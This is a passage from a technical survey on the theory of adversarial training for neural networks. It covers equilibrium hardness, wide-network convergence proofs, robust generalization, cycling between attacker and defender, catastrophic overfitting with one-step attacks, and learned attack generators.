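One way to make a deep network's game concave for the attacker is to let the attacker randomize over a fixed list of alterations. The expected loss is then linear in the probabilities, as with any mixed strategy, and therefore concave, whatever the network. In the example with two tied attacks, equal probabilities give the average gradient (1, 0), which is the direction DDi uses. But an image's threat set is far too large to list in full, and a short list would leave out most of the attacks that matter.

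Without concavity, it is unclear what training should converge to. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan propose local minimax points, where the attacker can't gain from a small change, and the defender can't gain from one if the attacker may respond with a small change of its own. They prove that when the attacker's steps are much larger than the defender's, gradient descent-ascent is stable only at these points, apart from degenerate cases.

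The defender's best choice may not be a point where both players' gradients vanish. In an example from the same paper, the defender picks x between −1 and 1, the attacker picks y between −2π and 2π, and the loss is 0.2xy − cos y. At x = 0, the attacks y = π and y = −π tie with a loss of 1. Moving x either way raises the worst-case loss by about 0.63 times the distance, so x = 0 is optimal. But with the attack fixed at π or −π, the slope in x is about 0.63 or −0.63, so an algorithm that searches for points where both gradients vanish would miss this solution.

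Finding even an approximate local equilibrium, a point where neither player can gain more than a small amount by a small move, can be hard. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2021) proves that this problem is PPAD-complete, which makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general finite game, for which no efficient algorithm is known. The paper also proves, without any unproven assumption, that a method that only evaluates the loss and its gradients can need exponentially many evaluations. For minimization alone, finding an approximate stationary point takes only polynomially many.

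Their proof used constraints that link the players' choices, but in adversarial training the threat set doesn't depend on the weights. In *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (2025), Martino Bernasconi and Matteo Castiglioni showed that the problem remains PPAD-hard when each player has separate constraints, even if these are just a lower and an upper limit on each variable, as in an l-infinity budget.

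Worst-case hardness applies to new algorithms too, but they may still behave better near an equilibrium. In *Controlled-Minimax*, Luo, Chen and Zhu (2026) add a damping force to gradient descent-ascent so that the players stop circling each other. They claim that this makes any equilibrium locally stable, with deviations dying out exponentially. Their proof shows only that the parameters stop moving, and their equations allow them to stop anywhere. For example, the loss θφ has its equilibrium at (0, 0), and a damping strength of 3 with no other correction satisfies their condition. If the parameters start with the velocity that gradient descent-ascent would give them, they stop at 95% of their original distance from the equilibrium. In the paper's experiments on a two-parameter game, the method did spiral in to the equilibrium, so the program does better than the proof guarantees. They also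 tested the method on image generators, but not on adversarially trained classifiers.

Hardness results of this kind concern the hardest loss functions anyone can construct, so they don't imply that training usually fails on photographs. A defender only needs weights with a low worst-case loss, not a local equilibrium. But it is difficult to check that the worst-case loss is low. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying properties of a ReLU network over a range of inputs is NP-complete.

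## Can adversarial training of very wide networks be proved to succeed?

For a general loss, the best guarantee so far is that training approaches a stationary point, which can be a useless classifier. Much stronger results exist for networks with an enormous number of neurons in each layer. Such a network can fit its training data with only small changes to its random starting weights, and while the weights stay close to their starting values, the loss is almost convex in them. Gradient descent can't get stuck at a bad stationary point on a convex loss.

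### Why a wide network is almost linear in its weights

Consider a two-layer network with m neurons and one output,

$$f(W,x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{r=1}^{m}a_r\,\sigma(w_r\cdot x),$$

where σ is the activation function, each $a_r$ is a fixed +1 or −1, and training changes only the weight vectors $w_r$, which start out random. The input x has length 1. Suppose σ is smooth, with a slope of at most 1 that changes at a rate of at most 1, and suppose training moves the weights by a total distance of R. The part of the output that is linear in this movement can be as large as R. The rest is at most $R^2/(2\sqrt m)$, because each neuron moves only a little and curvature matters only for large movements. With R = 10, that is at most 0.5 for 10,000 neurons and 0.05 for a million.

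Near its initial weights, a very wide network's output is nearly linear in the weights. The loss is convex in the output, so for any fixed input it is also nearly convex in the weights in that region. Theorists call this the neural tangent kernel regime, after a function that compares the network's weight gradients at two inputs.

Proofs for ordinary training use this function to follow the network's outputs on the n training images. How fast these outputs change depends on an n-by-n matrix that compares the gradients for each pair of images. If the matrix's smallest eigenvalue stays above zero, the training loss shrinks at a steady rate until it is close to zero.

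This argument fails under adversarial training because the attacker submits different images after every update, so the matrix that governed the last step can't be used to predict the next one. The altered images can also change abruptly with a small change in the weights. In the earlier example with loss θδ, the best attack switches from −1 to 1 as θ passes zero. A heuristic attack such as PGD may find a damaging alteration at one set of weights and miss it at a slightly different one, in which case the loss measured in training isn't a continuous function of the weights.

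### Treating the attacker as an opponent in online learning

*Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, by Ruiqi Gao, Tianle Cai and colleagues, gets around this with an idea from online learning. In each round, a learner picks weights, an opponent then picks a convex loss function, and the learner incurs that loss and takes a gradient step. The opponent's choices don't need to follow any pattern.

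Let $W^*$ be any fixed set of weights within distance R of the start, and let $g_t$ be the gradient of the round's loss $\ell_t$. One step with learning rate η gives

$$\|W_{t+1}-W^*\|^2=\|W_t-W^*\|^2-2\eta\,g_t\cdot(W_t-W^*)+\eta^2\|g_t\|^2 .$$

By convexity, $g_t\cdot(W_t-W^*)$ is at least $\ell_t(W_t)-\ell_t(W^*)$. So whenever the learner does worse than $W^*$ would have done, it moves closer to $W^*$, apart from a small error. It can't keep getting closer forever. If the gradients have length at most G, adding up T rounds gives

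$$\frac1T\sum_t\ell_t(W_t)\;\le\;\frac1T\sum_t\ell_t(W^*)+\frac{R^2}{2\eta T}+\frac{\eta G^2}{2}.$$

In adversarial training, $\ell_t$ is the loss on images that the attacker altered to fool $W_t$. The worst attack on $W^*$ itself would raise its loss at least as much as these images do, so $\ell_t(W^*)$ is at most the worst-case loss of $W^*$. The average loss during training therefore exceeds the worst-case loss of the best nearby network by at most the last two terms, plus an error of order $R^2/\sqrt m$ because the loss is not exactly convex. With R = 10, G = 1, η = 0.05 and 40,000 updates, the last two terms add up to 0.05.

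Gao and colleagues prove that adversarial training of a two-layer network with smooth activations gets within τ of the best nearby network. The proof requires a width of order $R^4/\tau^2$. They also prove a version for ReLU networks with H layers, provided that the algorithm returns the weights to a small region around their starting values after each update. This requires a width of order $R^9H^{16}/\tau^7$, which for three layers, R = 1 and τ = 0.1 is about 4 × 10¹⁴ neurons per layer, ignoring constants. The required width grows with the number of layers, although deeper networks usually do better in practice.

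The attack only has to stay within the threat set. It doesn't have to find the worst alteration or be continuous.

### Is there a robust network near the start?

The bound is of little use if every network near the initial weights has a high worst-case loss. Gao and colleagues show that a sufficiently wide two-layer network has robust weights near its initial ones. However, they compute the required width explicitly only for the squared ReLU activation, where it grows like $(1/\tau)^{d+1}$ for inputs with d dimensions. For CIFAR-10 images, d is 3,072, so τ = 0.1 gives a factor of 10³⁰⁷³.

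The exponent arises because the attacker can choose the point. Standard results on random neurons show that a wide network can match a robust target function on average over the sphere of unit-length inputs. But a small mean squared error still allows a narrow spike where the network is wrong by τ, and the attacker would look for that spike. If the functions change at a limited rate, the spike is about τ wide in each of the sphere's d − 1 directions, so it adds about $\tau^{d-1}\times\tau^2$ to the mean squared error. The mean squared error has to be smaller than that to rule out such a spike.

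Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020), in *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*, avoid the exponential dependence on d by assuming that the training images are well separated. Every two images must be at least δ apart, with δ more than twice the attacker's Euclidean budget ρ, and the bounds depend on $\gamma=\delta(\delta-2\rho)$. They then write down a robust function explicitly:

$$f^*(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i\,q(x_i\cdot x).$$

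Here q is a polynomial that approximates a step function. For unit-length images, the inner product $x_i\cdot x$ measures closeness, so q should be about 1 when x is an altered version of $x_i$ and about 0 when it is an altered version of any other image. If all images are at least 1 apart and the budget is 0.1, an altered image has an inner product of at least 0.995 with its own original. It is at least 0.9 away from every other original, so those inner products are at most 0.595. The polynomial can therefore rise from about 0 to about 1 between 0.595 and 0.995, and a wider gap allows a lower degree.

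Near its starting weights, a wide ReLU network can approximate a polynomial of moderate degree. The approximation must hold at every input simultaneously, because the attacker can choose any of them. Zhang and colleagues show that, for a single input and a network of width $m$, the near-linear approximation fails with probability about $\exp(-m^{1/3})$. A grid fine enough to represent all inputs in $d$ dimensions has about $\exp(d\log m)$ points, so a width polynomial in $d$ is enough to make failure at any grid point unlikely.

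| Theorem | Assumptions | Width | Updates | Conclusion about the training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, deep networks | H layers, ReLU, projection after each update | $R^9H^{16}/\tau^7$, and at least $d^2$ | $R^2H^2/\tau^2$ | Loss against the training attack is within τ of the lowest worst-case loss near the start |
| Gao and colleagues, two layers | Squared ReLU; no altered image coincides with, or is the exact opposite of, one with a different label | $(1/\tau)^{d+1}\log(1/\tau)$, times a constant that depends on the data | $\sqrt m/\tau$ | Loss against the training attack is at most τ |
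| Zhang and colleagues | Two layers, ReLU, images separated with constant γ | Polynomial in d and $(n/\tau)^{1/\gamma}$ | $R^2/\tau^2$, with R polynomial in $(n/\tau)^{1/\gamma}$ | Loss against the training attack is at most τ |

The polynomial bound in the last row improves how the required width scales, but neither proof covers a network that anyone could build. In the example γ is 0.8, and for 1,000 images and τ = 0.1, the formula of Zhang and colleagues allows q a degree of up to 392. Their bound on the size of its coefficients is then around 10⁷⁰⁹, and the width in the proof grows with these coefficients. If the closest pair of images is 0.2 apart and the budget is 0.05, γ drops to 0.02 and the exponent 1/γ rises from 1.25 to 50. Zhang and colleagues measured the distance from 500 sampled CIFAR-10 images to their nearest neighbours and found very few close pairs. They suggest dropping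 those few images and counting them as errors. They also note that their bound stays exponential in 1/γ even as the budget shrinks to zero, where ordinary training needs only a polynomial width.

### Robust fitting takes more capacity

Some of the extra size is unavoidable. Gao and colleagues compare families of classifiers by their VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family can label in every possible way. Some families of neural networks with VC dimension of order n log n can fit any labels on n points. A family that can fit any labels on n separated points *robustly*, meaning with the right label throughout a ball around each point, must have a VC dimension of at least about nd/2.

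The proof covers many points with few balls. It uses n/2 clusters that are far apart, each made of d points very close together, one along each coordinate direction. A flat boundary can split the d points of a cluster in any way. A ball's surface is nearly flat up close, so two separate balls can do the same, with one covering the points labelled +1 and the other those labelled −1. A family that can label any n balls can therefore give all nd/2 points any labels. For 50,000 images with 3,072 colour values each, that is 76.8 million points.

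Conversely, *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (2022) shows that nd weights, up to logarithmic factors, are enough for a ReLU network to fit n separated points robustly. For networks of moderate depth, the two bounds nearly match. Both are worst-case bounds over data and labels, so a particular data set may need far fewer weights. For example, d + 1 weights are enough if a straight boundary separates the classes by more than the budget.

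### From the training attack to every allowed attack

Gao et al. and Zhang et al. bound the loss on training images altered by the attack used in training. Their theorems hold even for an attack that never changes anything, in which case they imply only that ordinary training fits the data. If the attack always finds the worst alteration, the same inequality bounds the worst-case loss. PGD's strength lies somewhere between these extremes, and the proofs don't establish where.

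Training can cover every allowed alteration by replacing the attack with an upper bound on the worst-case loss. Interval bound propagation computes such a bound by tracking the range of values that the budget permits at each neuron. *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) proves that this training can bring a wide two-layer ReLU network to zero robust error on the training images. The proof assumes infinitely small gradient steps and two classes.

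Their theorem also requires a tiny budget ε, and extra width can't make up for a larger one. The method treats each neuron as if it could face its own worst alteration, which makes the bound too pessimistic. At the start of training, the excess grows like $\varepsilon\sqrt m$. The progress the proof can guarantee also grows like $\sqrt m$, so widening the network helps only if ε is below a fixed limit. In the theorem, this limit has $n^3$ in its denominator, but the inequality in the proof leads to $d^{2.5}n^4$, which is about 10²³ for 10,000 handwritten digits.

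The experiments trained networks to tell handwritten 2s from 5s. With a perturbation budget of ε = 0.04, the training error stayed far from zero even with 80,000 neurons, and with larger budgets the networks did no better than chance. These results are consistent with the theorem, but the theorem gives only a sufficient condition for success, so it can't explain why training failed. Practitioners usually avoid such failures by raising ε gradually during training, which the analysis doesn't cover.

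For linear models, the worst attack has an exact formula, so training can use the worst attack itself. Suppose two classes are separable with a largest possible margin of 1, measured as the distance from the boundary to the closest points, and the attacker has a Euclidean budget of 0.9. The worst attack lowers the score by 0.9 times the length of the weight vector w. A boundary with a margin of 0.8 therefore misclassifies its closest points under attack, and larger weights increase the loss on them. Any boundary that fits the attacked data must have a margin above 0.9. In ordinary training, a margin of 0.8 would be enough, because scaling up the weights drives the loss to zero.

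Zachary Charles and colleagues, in *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (2019), showed that adversarial training with gradient steps reaches a large margin in polynomially many updates, while ordinary gradient training may need exponentially many. They also found that adversarial training may need exponentially many rounds if the defender completely refits the model to all the attacks so far. Yan Li and colleagues (2020) proved that with a Euclidean budget, the direction of w approaches the largest-margin direction at a rate of about $1/\sqrt T$, compared with $1/\log T$ for training on clean data. Ignoring constants, these rates give 0.001 and 0.07 after a million updates.

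Mianjy and Arora, in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks* (2023), extend results of this kind to two-layer networks of any width, without requiring the weights to stay near their starting values. They use the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a constant α instead of setting them to zero, and assume that some straight boundary separates the classes by more than the budget. They also analyse the PGD attack itself, modified so that the attacker maximizes −log(1 + exp(z)) rather than the usual log(1 + exp(−z)), where z is the margin. With two classes, the same alteration maximizes both losses, since both rise as z falls. But when the network confidently classifies an image correctly, the usual loss is almost flat, while the new one has a slope of almost 1 in magnitude, so the attacker still has a direction to follow.

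With α = 1, the network is linear and the guarantee covers every error. For inputs of length at most 1, a margin of 0.3 and a budget of 0.1, about 1.5 million updates, each using a new labelled example, guarantee a robust test error of at most 10% on average. With a budget of 0.2, the same guarantee takes 7.4 million updates.

For a real network, the guarantee counts an attack only if it makes the network wrong by some minimum amount. Mianjy and Arora say that this minimum can be arbitrarily small if the output weights start small enough. But smaller output weights shrink all the network's outputs by the same factor, so exactly the same errors go uncounted. The data here also always allow a robust linear classifier, so the theorem covers only problems that don't require a network.

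### From training images to new ones

Low robust error on the training images doesn't imply low robust error on new ones, which can be much harder to achieve. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* proves that low robust test error can require a network whose size is exponential in d, even when a straight boundary separates the two classes. In those cases the boundary's margin can't exceed the budget, because otherwise a linear classifier would be enough. If the data lie on a surface with only k dimensions, a network of size exponential in k is enough, which may partly explain why robust classification of images is feasible.

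Li and Telgarsky (2023), in *On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error*, prove that adversarial training of a two-layer ReLU network near its starting weights can get arbitrarily close to the lowest adversarial risk of any classifier. The result holds for nearly any distribution of two-class data, even with noisy labels. Because the lowest possible risk may be well above zero, they compare the trained network with a good reference network, much as the online-learning argument does, rather than try to show that training fits every training example. They then show that each network's risk on the sample is close to its risk on the population.

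This last step limits the width. An attacker can increase the gap between training and test loss, and the bound on this increase grows with the square root of the width divided by the number of images, n. Li and Telgarsky therefore let the width grow like $\sqrt n$, with n updates at a learning rate of $n^{1/6}$. For a million images, that means 1,000 neurons, a million updates and a learning rate of 10. The earlier proofs needed far more neurons than images. An upper bound that grows with width doesn't prove that width is harmful, and Mądry and colleagues found wider networks more robust. Li and Telgarsky suggest that a small network may be unable to represent a robust classifier.

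Li and Telgarsky's training minimizes the logistic loss, but a network with nearly optimal loss can still have a much higher error rate than necessary. Suppose there are two equally common inputs with different labels, and the attacker can turn either into the other. The loss is lowest when the network outputs 0 everywhere. A network that outputs 0.001 at the +1 input and −0.001 at the −1 input has almost the same loss, yet the attacker can make it fail every time, whereas a constant answer would be right half the time. Moving the threshold from 0 to −0.001 gives that constant answer. Li and Telgarsky prove that, with the best threshold, the error rate exceeds the optimum by at most about 1.22 times the square root of the excess logistic loss, so an excess loss of 0.01 adds at most about 12 percentage points to the error rate.

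The theorem assumes an exact attack at every update and that training stops early. Early stopping is consistent with the 2020 finding by Leslie Rice and colleagues that, after a certain point, robust test error rises while robust training error keeps falling. But the stopping time in the proof is probably much earlier than that point. *On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error* leaves open whether training with a weaker attack such as PGD could give a similar guarantee.

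### Networks that learn features

Most of these proofs cover only training in which the weights stay near their random initial values, so the network can only recombine features that its random neurons already detect. Practical networks change what their neurons detect, and many researchers think this is why they work well. If so, the near-linear theorems may explain the success of a different procedure from the one used in practice.

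Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li made this objection precise in their 2020 work on feature purification. In their model, each input is a combination of a few active features out of many, plus noise. They proved that ordinary training of a two-layer ReLU network gives accurate but fragile classifiers, because each neuron picks up a faint mixture of all the features in addition to the ones it should detect. Suppose there are 10,000 neurons, each tuned to one of 10,000 features, and all share a mixture that gives every feature a weight of 0.01. Through this mixture, an input with ten active features shifts each neuron by at most 0.1, but an attacker who moves the input a distance of 0.5 along the mixture shifts every neuron by 0.5. Without the mixture, the same distance spread over all the features would shift each neuron by only 0.005, which is small enough for its threshold to filter out.

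Adversarial training removes the mixtures. Allen-Zhu and Li proved that training on a one-step gradient attack is enough to make the network robust to every alteration of the same size. Gao and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues could not show this. Allen-Zhu and Li also proved that on these data, no linear classifier, low-degree polynomial or near-linear version of the same network can be robust to alterations of that size, however it is trained. The near-linear theory therefore can't explain why adversarial training succeeds on these data.

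Binghui Li and Yuanzhi Li (2024) analyzed a related case, in which images are made of patches and contain two kinds of feature. Robust features are strong but appear in few patches, while fragile features are weak but appear in many. Suppose a robust feature adds 1 in one patch, a fragile feature adds 0.1 in each of twenty, and the attacker can change each patch by 0.15. On clean images the fragile feature contributes 2 and the robust one 1, so a simple learner relies on the fragile one. Under attack the fragile feature contributes −1 and the robust one still contributes 0.85, so training on attacked images shifts weight to the robust feature. Li and Li proved that gradient training behaves this way in a two-layer convolutional network, and experiments on three image data sets agreed with the proof.

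These analyses are closer than the near-linear ones to what practical training seems to do, but they assume artificial data, whereas the near-linear theorems hold for almost any separated data set. No result yet covers a deep network that learns its features from real images.

### Games between two networks

If the attacker is a network too, both players' losses are non-convex in their weights. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025), in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, prove that gradient training can still reach an equilibrium when the game is simple in terms of the networks' *outputs*. For example, let the defender's network output f and the attacker's output g, with the payoff

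$$\tfrac12f^2+fg-\tfrac12g^2 .$$

This is convex in f and concave in g, with an equilibrium at f = g = 0. A wide enough network can move its outputs in any direction through small changes to its weights, so training the weights works much like playing the simple game directly. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove that if the players take turns making single gradient steps, the distance to the equilibrium shrinks exponentially fast with high probability, provided that a saddle point exists and each two-layer network has a width of order $n^3/d$. For 50,000 examples of 3,072 values each, this width is about 40 billion neurons, ignoring constant factors.

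They say they avoid the neural tangent kernel regime, and they give explicit widths for finite networks. But the core of their proof shows that the weights never leave a ball around their random initialization, so it doesn't answer the objection about feature learning. The theorem also doesn't apply to adversarial training, although they name it as one of their motivating examples. The theorem requires each player's output to enter the shared part of the payoff linearly, as in the term fg, but an attacker's alteration passes through the defender's network, which responds to it nonlinearly.

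## When do attacker and defender cycle instead of settling?

In the last example from Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, the payoff is ½f² + fg − ½g², and the two squared terms pull the players back toward the equilibrium. Without them, only the product remains, as in a game where the defender picks x to minimize xy and the attacker picks y to maximize it. The only equilibrium is still at (0, 0), but ordinary gradient training no longer reaches it.

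### Circling in the smallest game

If both players take a gradient step of size η at the same moment, their new choices are

$$x'=x-\eta y,\qquad y'=y+\eta x .$$

When we square these and add them, the cross terms cancel:

$$x'^2+y'^2=(1+\eta^2)(x^2+y^2).$$

With η = 0.1, the squared distance from the equilibrium grows by a factor of 1.01 each round. Each step is perpendicular to the line from the players' position to the equilibrium, so the players circle it. They also drift outward, because a straight step along a circle's tangent ends slightly outside the circle. If they start at a distance of 1, they are 1.64 away after 100 rounds and about 145 away after 1,000. A smaller step size slows the outward spiral but doesn't reverse it.

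Taking turns helps a little. If the attacker responds to the defender's new x, the quantity x² − ηxy + y² never changes, so the players circle the equilibrium forever at a nearly constant distance.

Luo and colleagues trace such behaviour to a matrix of the payoff's second derivatives. For the payoff xy, its eigenvalues are i and −i, so the players' choices rotate with no inward pull. Curvature in each player's own choice adds that pull, as the penalty on large weights did in the prediction games. Adding 0.05x² − 0.05y² to the payoff changes the defender's step to 0.99x − 0.1y and the attacker's to 0.99y + 0.1x. The squared distance is then multiplied by 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901 each round, so it shrinks.

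The extragradient method, which G. M. Korpelevich published in 1976, gets the same effect without changing the payoff. Both players take a trial step, compute the gradients at the trial point, return to where they were and take the real step with those gradients. For the payoff xy the defender's real step is

$$x'=x-\eta(y+\eta x)=(1-\eta^2)x-\eta y,$$

which for η = 0.1 is exactly the step from the penalized game. The distance falls from 1 to 0.61 in 100 rounds, at the price of two gradients per round. Optimistic gradient steps avoid the second gradient by doubling the current one and subtracting the previous one. In this game they converge at about the same rate.

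### Averages can settle when the players don't

The defender moves by −ηy in each round, so the size of the average y over T rounds is the defender's net movement divided by ηT. If the players take turns with η = 0.1, they stay within about 1.03 of the equilibrium, so after 1,000 rounds both averages are within about 0.02 of zero. With simultaneous steps of the same size, the players spiral outward so far that the average is about 1.45 from zero after 1,000 rounds. Simultaneous steps with η = 0.01 keep the spiral small enough for the average to be within 0.03 of zero after 10,000 rounds.

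This works in every game that is convex for the defender and concave for the attacker. A player's regret is how much better, per round, the best single choice would have done in hindsight. The online-learning bound in the previous section is a bound on the defender's regret. Suppose the attacker's regret is $r_A$ and the defender's is $r_D$, and let bars denote averages over the rounds. By convexity, the average model does no worse against any fixed attack than the models did on average, and the attacker's regret limits how much that attack could have gained. The same reasoning applies to the average attack, and together they give

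$$\max_\varphi R(\bar\theta,\varphi)-\min_\theta R(\theta,\bar\varphi)\;\le\;r_A+r_D .$$

The value of the game lies between the two terms on the left, so if both regrets go to zero, both averages become optimal.

Low regret does not guarantee that the players' latest choices settle. Panayotis Mertikopoulos, Christos Papadimitriou and Georgios Piliouras proved this in *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning* (2018) for follow-the-regularized-leader, a large family of no-regret methods in which each player picks what would have done best so far, with a penalty that discourages extreme choices. In a finite zero-sum game where the equilibrium gives every strategy some probability, such as matching pennies, the continuous-time version repeatedly returns close to where it began, from almost every starting point, although its average still converges.

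A deep network's loss isn't convex in its weights, so a defender can't expect a network with the averaged weights of many networks to behave like those networks. It can instead store all the networks and use them as a randomized ensemble. The expected loss is linear in the probabilities of choosing each network, so the averaging argument applies if the defender can keep its regret low.

In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, each player best responds at each training step to the average of all the opponent's moves so far, not just the latest one. Julia Robinson proved the same year that these averages converge to an equilibrium in every finite zero-sum game.

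These guarantees weaken when the attacker has goals of its own and the game is no longer zero-sum. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out that no-regret play then reaches only coarse correlated equilibria. These are joint patterns of play in which neither player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed strategy. Other theorems in the same survey show that no general method always leads to a Nash equilibrium when each player adjusts only to its own payoffs.

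### A weak feature whose weight flips every round

Balcan and colleagues found a cycle in adversarial training itself. Their defender fits a linear classifier with weights w, using the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin), plus a penalty of λ‖w‖²/2. Given the label y, the features are independent and each has mean yμ, where μ can differ between features. A feature is weak if its mean is no larger in magnitude than the attacker's budget ε.

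Suppose a feature has a mean of 0.01 for inputs labelled +1 and −0.01 for the others, and the attacker can shift it by up to 0.02. The classifier starts by giving this feature a positive weight. The attacker then lowers the feature for inputs labelled +1, so their mean falls to −0.01, and raises it for the others. When the classifier is refitted to the attacked data, it gives the feature a negative weight. The next attack raises the mean for inputs labelled +1 from its original 0.01 to 0.03, so the weight becomes positive again. The cycle never ends, because the classifier always fits its weight to the last attack, and the next attack is large enough to reverse the sign of the mean.

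The non-convergence theorem adds one strong feature, which equals the label with probability p and its opposite otherwise. If each weak feature has a mean below half the budget and a bounded variance, and if the number of weak features and λ are large enough, then the weights never converge under alternating best responses. The proof shows that the squared change in the weights is at least the squared weight on the weak features, and that this weight does not shrink to zero. With 2,000 weak features of mean 0.01 and a budget just above 0.02, at least 35% of the squared weight stays on them when the theorem applies. For noisy features with a standard deviation of 1, p = 0.7 and λ = 20, the paper's simplified condition requires about 640,000 weak features.

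The same game has a pure Nash equilibrium, in which the attacker moves the strong features by the full budget but moves each weak feature only by its mean. The weak features then have a mean of zero and carry no information about the label, so the defender gives them zero weight, and the attacker gains nothing by moving them differently. Every equilibrium has the same classifier, because in a zero-sum game the classifier from one equilibrium is also a best response to the attack from any other, and the penalty on the weights makes the best response unique. The attacks can differ, because every allowed change to an input far from the boundary leaves the loss at zero.

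Alternating best responses miss this equilibrium because the attacker does best by using its whole budget whenever the weight isn't zero, so it has no reason to cancel a feature exactly. Fictitious play behaves better. The table shows the weak feature's mean for inputs labelled +1 when the defender refits on only the latest attack and when it refits on all attacks so far, as in fictitious play. If λ is large enough that every margin stays below 1, the refitted weight is proportional to this mean.

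| Round | Refit on the latest attack | Refit on all attacks so far |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered data | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 1 | −0.010 | −0.010 |
| 2 | 0.030 | 0.010 |
| 3 | −0.010 | 0.003 |
| 4 | 0.030 | 0 |

In the right-hand column the attacker has pushed the feature down three times and up once. The average push is −0.01, which is the equilibrium attack. Convergence can be much slower in other problems, as Charles and colleagues found for some separable data sets.

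Balcan and colleagues instead propose minimizing the adversarial risk directly, using the formula for a linear model's worst attack. A positive weight w on a weak feature then adds at most wμ to the margin on average, while the attack subtracts wε, which is larger. The best weight is therefore zero, and they prove that this method always gives weak features zero weight.

The experiment compared both methods on artificial data with a strong feature that was right 70% of the time and 2,000 weak features, each with a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.01. The attack budget was 0.02. The alternating method produced a classifier that was right on 100% of unaltered inputs and 0% of attacked ones. With equal weights, the weak features add up to an average of 20 with a standard deviation of 0.45, so the sum almost never has the wrong sign. The attack shifts each weak feature by 0.02, which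 moves the average sum to −20 and makes the classifier wrong. Direct minimization relied on the strong feature and was right on 70% of both unaltered and attacked inputs.

They also trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, with five gradient steps on the weights in each round. When the attacker could change each pixel by a quarter of its range, direct minimization reached about 80% robust accuracy by the tenth round, while the alternating method reached about 20%. The alternating method's weights also kept changing almost three times as much from round to round. When the limit was 96/255 of the range, the accuracies were about 50% and 0%, and at 128/255 both methods failed completely.

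With only one gradient step per round, however, the two methods were about equally robust. For a linear model with no zero weights and an exact attack, Danskin's theorem implies that the two methods take the same step, though Balcan and colleagues call the similar robustness surprising. The methods differ only when the defender takes further steps against the same attack, which is by then out of date. With two steps per round, the alternating method's robust accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower than with one, and with three it was almost 20 points lower, while direct minimization improved slightly.

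The non-convergence result therefore applies to a defender who refits almost completely before the attacker responds. Adversarial training on images usually takes one small step on the weights before computing new attacks, so it's much closer to direct minimization.

### Settling on a defense against one attack

A defender can also stop changing too early, at a model that beats only the attack it trains against. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio described an early case, which they called label leaking, in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016). Some of the networks they trained on one-step attacks classified the attacked images more accurately than unaltered ones. A one-step attack that uses the true label changes images in a simple, predictable way, and the network learns to recognize the change and infer the label from it. Balcan and colleagues' classifier does the same with its weak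 features. Kurakin and colleagues recommended attacks that use the network's own prediction or a different target label, so that the change doesn't reveal the true label.

One-step training can also collapse suddenly, a failure now known as catastrophic overfitting. *Fast Is Better Than Free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) showed that FGSM with a random starting point could train robust image classifiers almost as well as PGD with much less computation. Its CIFAR-10 network took six minutes to reach about 45% accuracy under PGD with a budget of 8/255. In some runs, though, accuracy under PGD fell to almost zero within a single pass through the data, while accuracy under the one-step attack stayed high.

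A small example shows how a network can defeat FGSM without becoming robust. Suppose the attacker can move an input by up to 1 along a line, and the network's margin after a move of δ is

$$1-5\delta(1-\delta).$$

At δ = 0 the margin falls as δ rises, so the one-step attack moves the full distance to δ = 1. The margin there is 1 again, so the attack seems to have no effect. At δ = 0.5, however, the margin is −0.25 and the network is wrong. PGD with steps of 0.25 finds this point in two steps. Training on the one-step attack does not penalize the dip, because the attack never produces points inside it.

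Wong and colleagues tested a few training images with PGD at regular intervals and stopped training when accuracy collapsed. Andriushchenko and Flammarion, in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), showed that the random start only postpones the problem to larger budgets, mostly because it makes the average alteration smaller. They observed the collapse even in a network with a single convolutional layer and linked it to a loss that stops being nearly linear within the threat set. In the example, the slope of the margin changes from −5 at the original input to +5 at the far end. Their remedy, GradAlign, penalizes the network when its gradients at the original image and at a random nearby point differ in direction. It prevented the collapse at every budget they tried, but computing the extra gradients took about as much time as fast training was meant to save.

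Later fixes needed less computation. Kim, Lee and Lee (2020) tried several fractions of the one-step move and trained on the smallest one that fooled the network, which finds the dip in the example directly. In *Make Some Noise* (2022), de Jorge and colleagues added stronger random noise before the step and didn't cut the result back to the budget, matching GradAlign's robustness with about a third of the computation. The collapse also depends on the data. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues triggered it at budgets that are normally safe by adding a faint pattern to each image that revealed its class.

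### Attackers that learn

All these attackers start a new search for each input. A defender can instead train an attacker, usually a second network, which keeps what it has learned from one input to the next. Haldar and Song (2023), in *On Neural Network Approximation of Ideal Adversarial Attack*, prove that such a network can approximate the best attack on a smooth model as closely as desired. Once trained, it produces attacks without computing gradients of the model under attack. Their paper also has a theorem on the convergence of adversarial training as the number of training examples grows, but it doesn't show that two networks that take turns updating will settle.

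In *Adversarial Example Games* (2020), Joey Bose and colleagues trained an attack generator to fool models it couldn't query. They trained it against a classifier that kept adapting to its attacks. The generator couldn't rely on one classifier's quirks for long, so its attacks also worked on unseen models of the same kind. This fits Frank and Niles-Weed's explanation of transfer attacks.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) applies the idea to a model that checks mathematical reasoning one step at a time. A generator rewrites correct steps into wrong ones, and the checker tries to catch them. The generator scores 1 for a wrong step that the checker accepts, 0 for one the checker catches and −1 for failing to introduce an error. The players take turns, making five updates each, and use the optimistic steps described earlier. Language models guided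 by the trained checker were on average 3.4 percentage points more accurate than those guided by the strongest earlier checker.

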